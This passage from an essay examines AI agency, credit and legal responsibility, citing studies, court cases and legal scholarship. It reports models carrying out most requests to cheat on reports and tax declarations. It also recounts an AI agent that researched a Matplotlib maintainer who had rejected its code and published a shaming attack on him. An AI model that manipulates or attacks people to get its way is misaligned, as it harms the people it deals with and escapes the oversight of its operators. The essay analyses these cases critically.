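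In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human and for a language model. They described about a quarter of these as asking for some cheating, and they didn't ask models to cheat significantly more than humans. But in this experiment and a similar one about declaring income for tax, models carried out roughly 60 to 95 per cent of the requests to cheat as much as possible, while humans carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent, even though those who refused lost money.

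The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which are all old by now, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Even with these models, compliance fell sharply when the researchers added an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's instructions. But the comparison does show that a person who delegates to another person gives up some control, because the helper may refuse. The models mostly left that control with the user, which fits the tool view but is also how a very obedient agent would behave.

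### Who deserves the credit

When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, a DeepMind employee sat at the board and placed the stones where the program recommended. Nyholm (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement*, asks whether this man had gained the ability to beat a world champion. He placed every stone deliberately, yet it would be odd to congratulate him on the victory. Nyholm and his co-authors argued in an earlier paper that people who prompt a chatbot are in a similar position, because typing a prompt takes no particular talent or effort.

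Deserving credit therefore takes more than acting. Ana sent the message threatening to complain to the regulator, so if it works, the success is partly her doing. But she doesn't deserve praise for its clever wording, and perhaps nobody does. That doesn't mean the model deserves the praise instead. When someone wins a lottery, neither the winner nor the machine that drew the numbers deserves credit.

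A few scientific papers had listed AI systems as authors by 2023. Draxler and colleagues report that the journal Nature, among others, responded with a policy against this and recommended mentioning the tools in the methods section instead. If a language model found a mathematical proof with little help, the paper could name the mathematician who wrote the prompt, the company that built the model, or the model itself.

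These three answers need not disagree about who did the mathematics, because naming someone as an author both credits them with the work and makes them responsible for it. Draxler and colleagues cite the criteria of a committee of medical journal editors, which require an author to have contributed substantially to the work and to take responsibility for it. The mathematician could believe that the model found the proof by itself and still keep its name off the paper, because the model can't take responsibility for a mistake. A company can put its name on a proof to vouch for it, whether or not the company is a group agent that could have found one.

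Responsibility matters somewhat less when a computer has checked the proof, since readers don't have to trust the author's reasoning. Someone still has to vouch that the checked statement is the theorem people care about. But the more of this vouching a machine can do, the weaker the case for denying a model authorship because it can't take responsibility, and the more authorship depends on what the model contributed.

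It can be hard to establish how much people guided a model's work. Imagine that a company's AI agents search DNA databases and find a new enzyme. The company says the agents worked on their own, but an outsider suspects that its biologists guided them. Records of the search could help settle who is right. If a biologist told the agents which family of enzymes to examine, she deserves much of the credit for the discovery. That wouldn't show that the agents contributed nothing, because a doctoral student still does the search herself when her supervisor tells her where to look. If another laboratory had already found the enzyme, it would deserve credit for finding it first, even if the agents later found it without any help.

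### "The bot acted on its own"

People are usually more willing to pass on blame than credit. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the programming library Matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an AI agent that someone had set up with a platform called OpenClaw. According to Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, the agent then researched Shambaugh and published an attack on him on its blog. In the post, it presented a routine technical decision as prejudice and tried to shame him into accepting the code. The person responsible for the agent later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and said it had acted on its own, with little oversight.

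The operator's statement is limited evidence about the agent, because he had an obvious reason to make it and nobody could question him. If it is true, nobody told the agent to attack Shambaugh, and the attack was its own way of getting the code accepted. That would be stronger evidence of goal pursuit than a rude reply, since the agent met an obstacle, gathered information and tried something else. The operator could still be responsible for the attack, just as a dog owner can be responsible for a bite he didn't command.

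In *The Phantom Agent*, the legal scholars Gervais and Nay (2026) base their account on a similar distinction between status and attribution. Status is whether something is a legal person, with rights and duties, and attribution is whose intentions and responsibility a court will see in an act. A third layer, governance, covers practical arrangements such as regulation and insurance. Courts already attribute intentions without determining what anyone was actually thinking. In the American case Lucy v. Zehmer (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had only been joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct had reasonably led the buyer to believe he was serious. Courts also convict companies of crimes that require intent.

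American statutes on electronic commerce even provide for contracts that software makes without human review. Gervais and Nay explain that the decision to use the software for such transactions supplies the intention a contract requires. Under such a rule, Ana accepted the 40 euros, although she might still dispute whether she had authorised the program to settle. A court could reach that conclusion without deciding whether the program wanted anything.

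To help courts decide when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, Gervais and Nay propose five factors:

| Factor | It counts more when | Ana's overnight program |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | The system chooses means that nobody specified | It chose to settle for half |
| Goal persistence | It adapts to obstacles and keeps to its objective | It sent four messages, but gave up half the money |
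| Inducement of reliance | Its design leads people to trust it | Ana trusted it enough to go to bed |
| Opacity | Nobody can reconstruct why it acted | It may be impossible to say why half was enough |
| Deployment context | The stakes are high or the users vulnerable | The dispute was over 80 euros |

Gervais and Nay tested persistence by telling an AI agent to build a working server with a login system, then sabotaging the job with missing software, blocked files and similar problems. In 50 runs, the agent never switched to a different objective, even when it gave up. This is what the second factor requires, but the objective came from the instruction, as it did in Everitt and colleagues' tests.

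Only the first two factors resemble tests of agency. A program doesn't come closer to having intentions because its workings are harder to understand or because its users are children. Opacity is on the list because everyone involved might escape liability if victims had to prove which human decision led to the harm and nobody could reconstruct it. Gervais and Nay say the factors justify attribution for particular legal purposes, and that the same conduct might count as intentional in a civil claim for harm but not in a criminal trial. If having an intention is a fact about the system, it can't depend on which kind of court hears the case.

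The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin reach similar practical conclusions from the opposite premise, that current AI agents lack intentions in the human sense. They worry that people could escape liability by using these agents wherever the law requires intent. They would therefore apply objective standards, either ascribing an intention or judging whether conduct was reasonable. Scholars can disagree about whether a program has intentions and still largely agree about who should be liable, which is good evidence that the second question doesn't depend on the first.

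After Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in Moffatt v. Air Canada, as the law firm Jones Walker explains in an article on Mondaq. The firm also describes a California statute, signed in October 2025, that bars people who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves in a civil case by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm or that someone else was partly at fault.

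The tribunal's decision in Moffatt fits equally well with the view that the chatbot was a tool and the view that it acted on the airline's behalf. The airline would also have had to answer for a human employee who gave the same wrong information at a desk, so its liability doesn't show that the chatbot wasn't an agent.

### Does responsibility follow agency?

Gervais and Nay oppose making AI systems legal persons. They think personhood would grant unnecessary rights and could shift blame away from people who still have control. A system is also hard to punish or deter, and it can "shape shift" into a different one. Truthdig's essay, by a doctor and bioethicist, calls the danger of shifting blame "responsibility laundering". It recommends that every agent have a named human who sets limits on what it may do, can switch it off and answers for it afterwards. Such limits might have allowed Ana's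 program to write only to the provider and required it to stop if the offer was below 80 euros.

This approach depends on finding the operator. Shambaugh heard from the operator only anonymously, so a rule holding operators responsible would have helped him little unless someone could identify the man. Gervais and Nay themselves point out that in several American states an AI system can lawfully run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. A victim could sue the company as a legal person, but if it had no money, there might be nobody else to pay.

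Even so, their approach shows why two common arguments about agency fail. Some people argue that a model can't be an agent because a human must answer for whatever it does. Operators argue that the human needn't answer because the model acted. Both arguments assume that responsibility goes to whoever acted, but employers pay for their employees' mistakes and owners pay for their dogs' bites, even though the employee or the dog acted. Several parties can also share liability without forming a combined agent, as when two factories separately poison the same river. So if a court divided the blame for Ana's settlement between her and the developer, that wouldn't show that they had acted together.

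Something can also act without being responsible for what it does. A toddler may pour milk into Ana's router deliberately, to see what happens, but nobody would make him pay for it or think him wicked. A model could be in the same position if it pursues goals but lacks the ability to take on commitments and answer for them, which Keshet thinks moral responsibility requires. According to Truthdig's essay, an AI agent can simulate regret but can't bear a sanction, repair the damage or apologise. This is at least partly wrong about repair, because an agent that can publish an attack can also take it down and publish a correction. The point about sanctions is stronger, because shutting the agent down would prevent further attacks but would punish it only if it had something to lose.

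Blame still depends on agency in one respect, because it makes no sense to blame a thing that did nothing. But whether the Matplotlib agent wasn't an agent in any demanding sense or was one that can't answer for what it does, any blame must go to the same people for the same reasons. The operator gave a program the means to publish and then hardly watched it. That was his own act, and he can be at fault for it whether the attack was the program's act, his own indirect act or a mere event. If he had taken every reasonable precaution, he might not be to blame, though a court could still make him pay damages.

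Whether the agent had aims could change how Shambaugh should understand what happened to him. If nothing behind the post had any aim, and the operator had been careful, then the post hurt him without wronging him, much as a falling branch would, however malicious the words looked. If the agent was trying to shame him into accepting its code, then something set out to harm him, even if it makes no sense to demand an apology from it.
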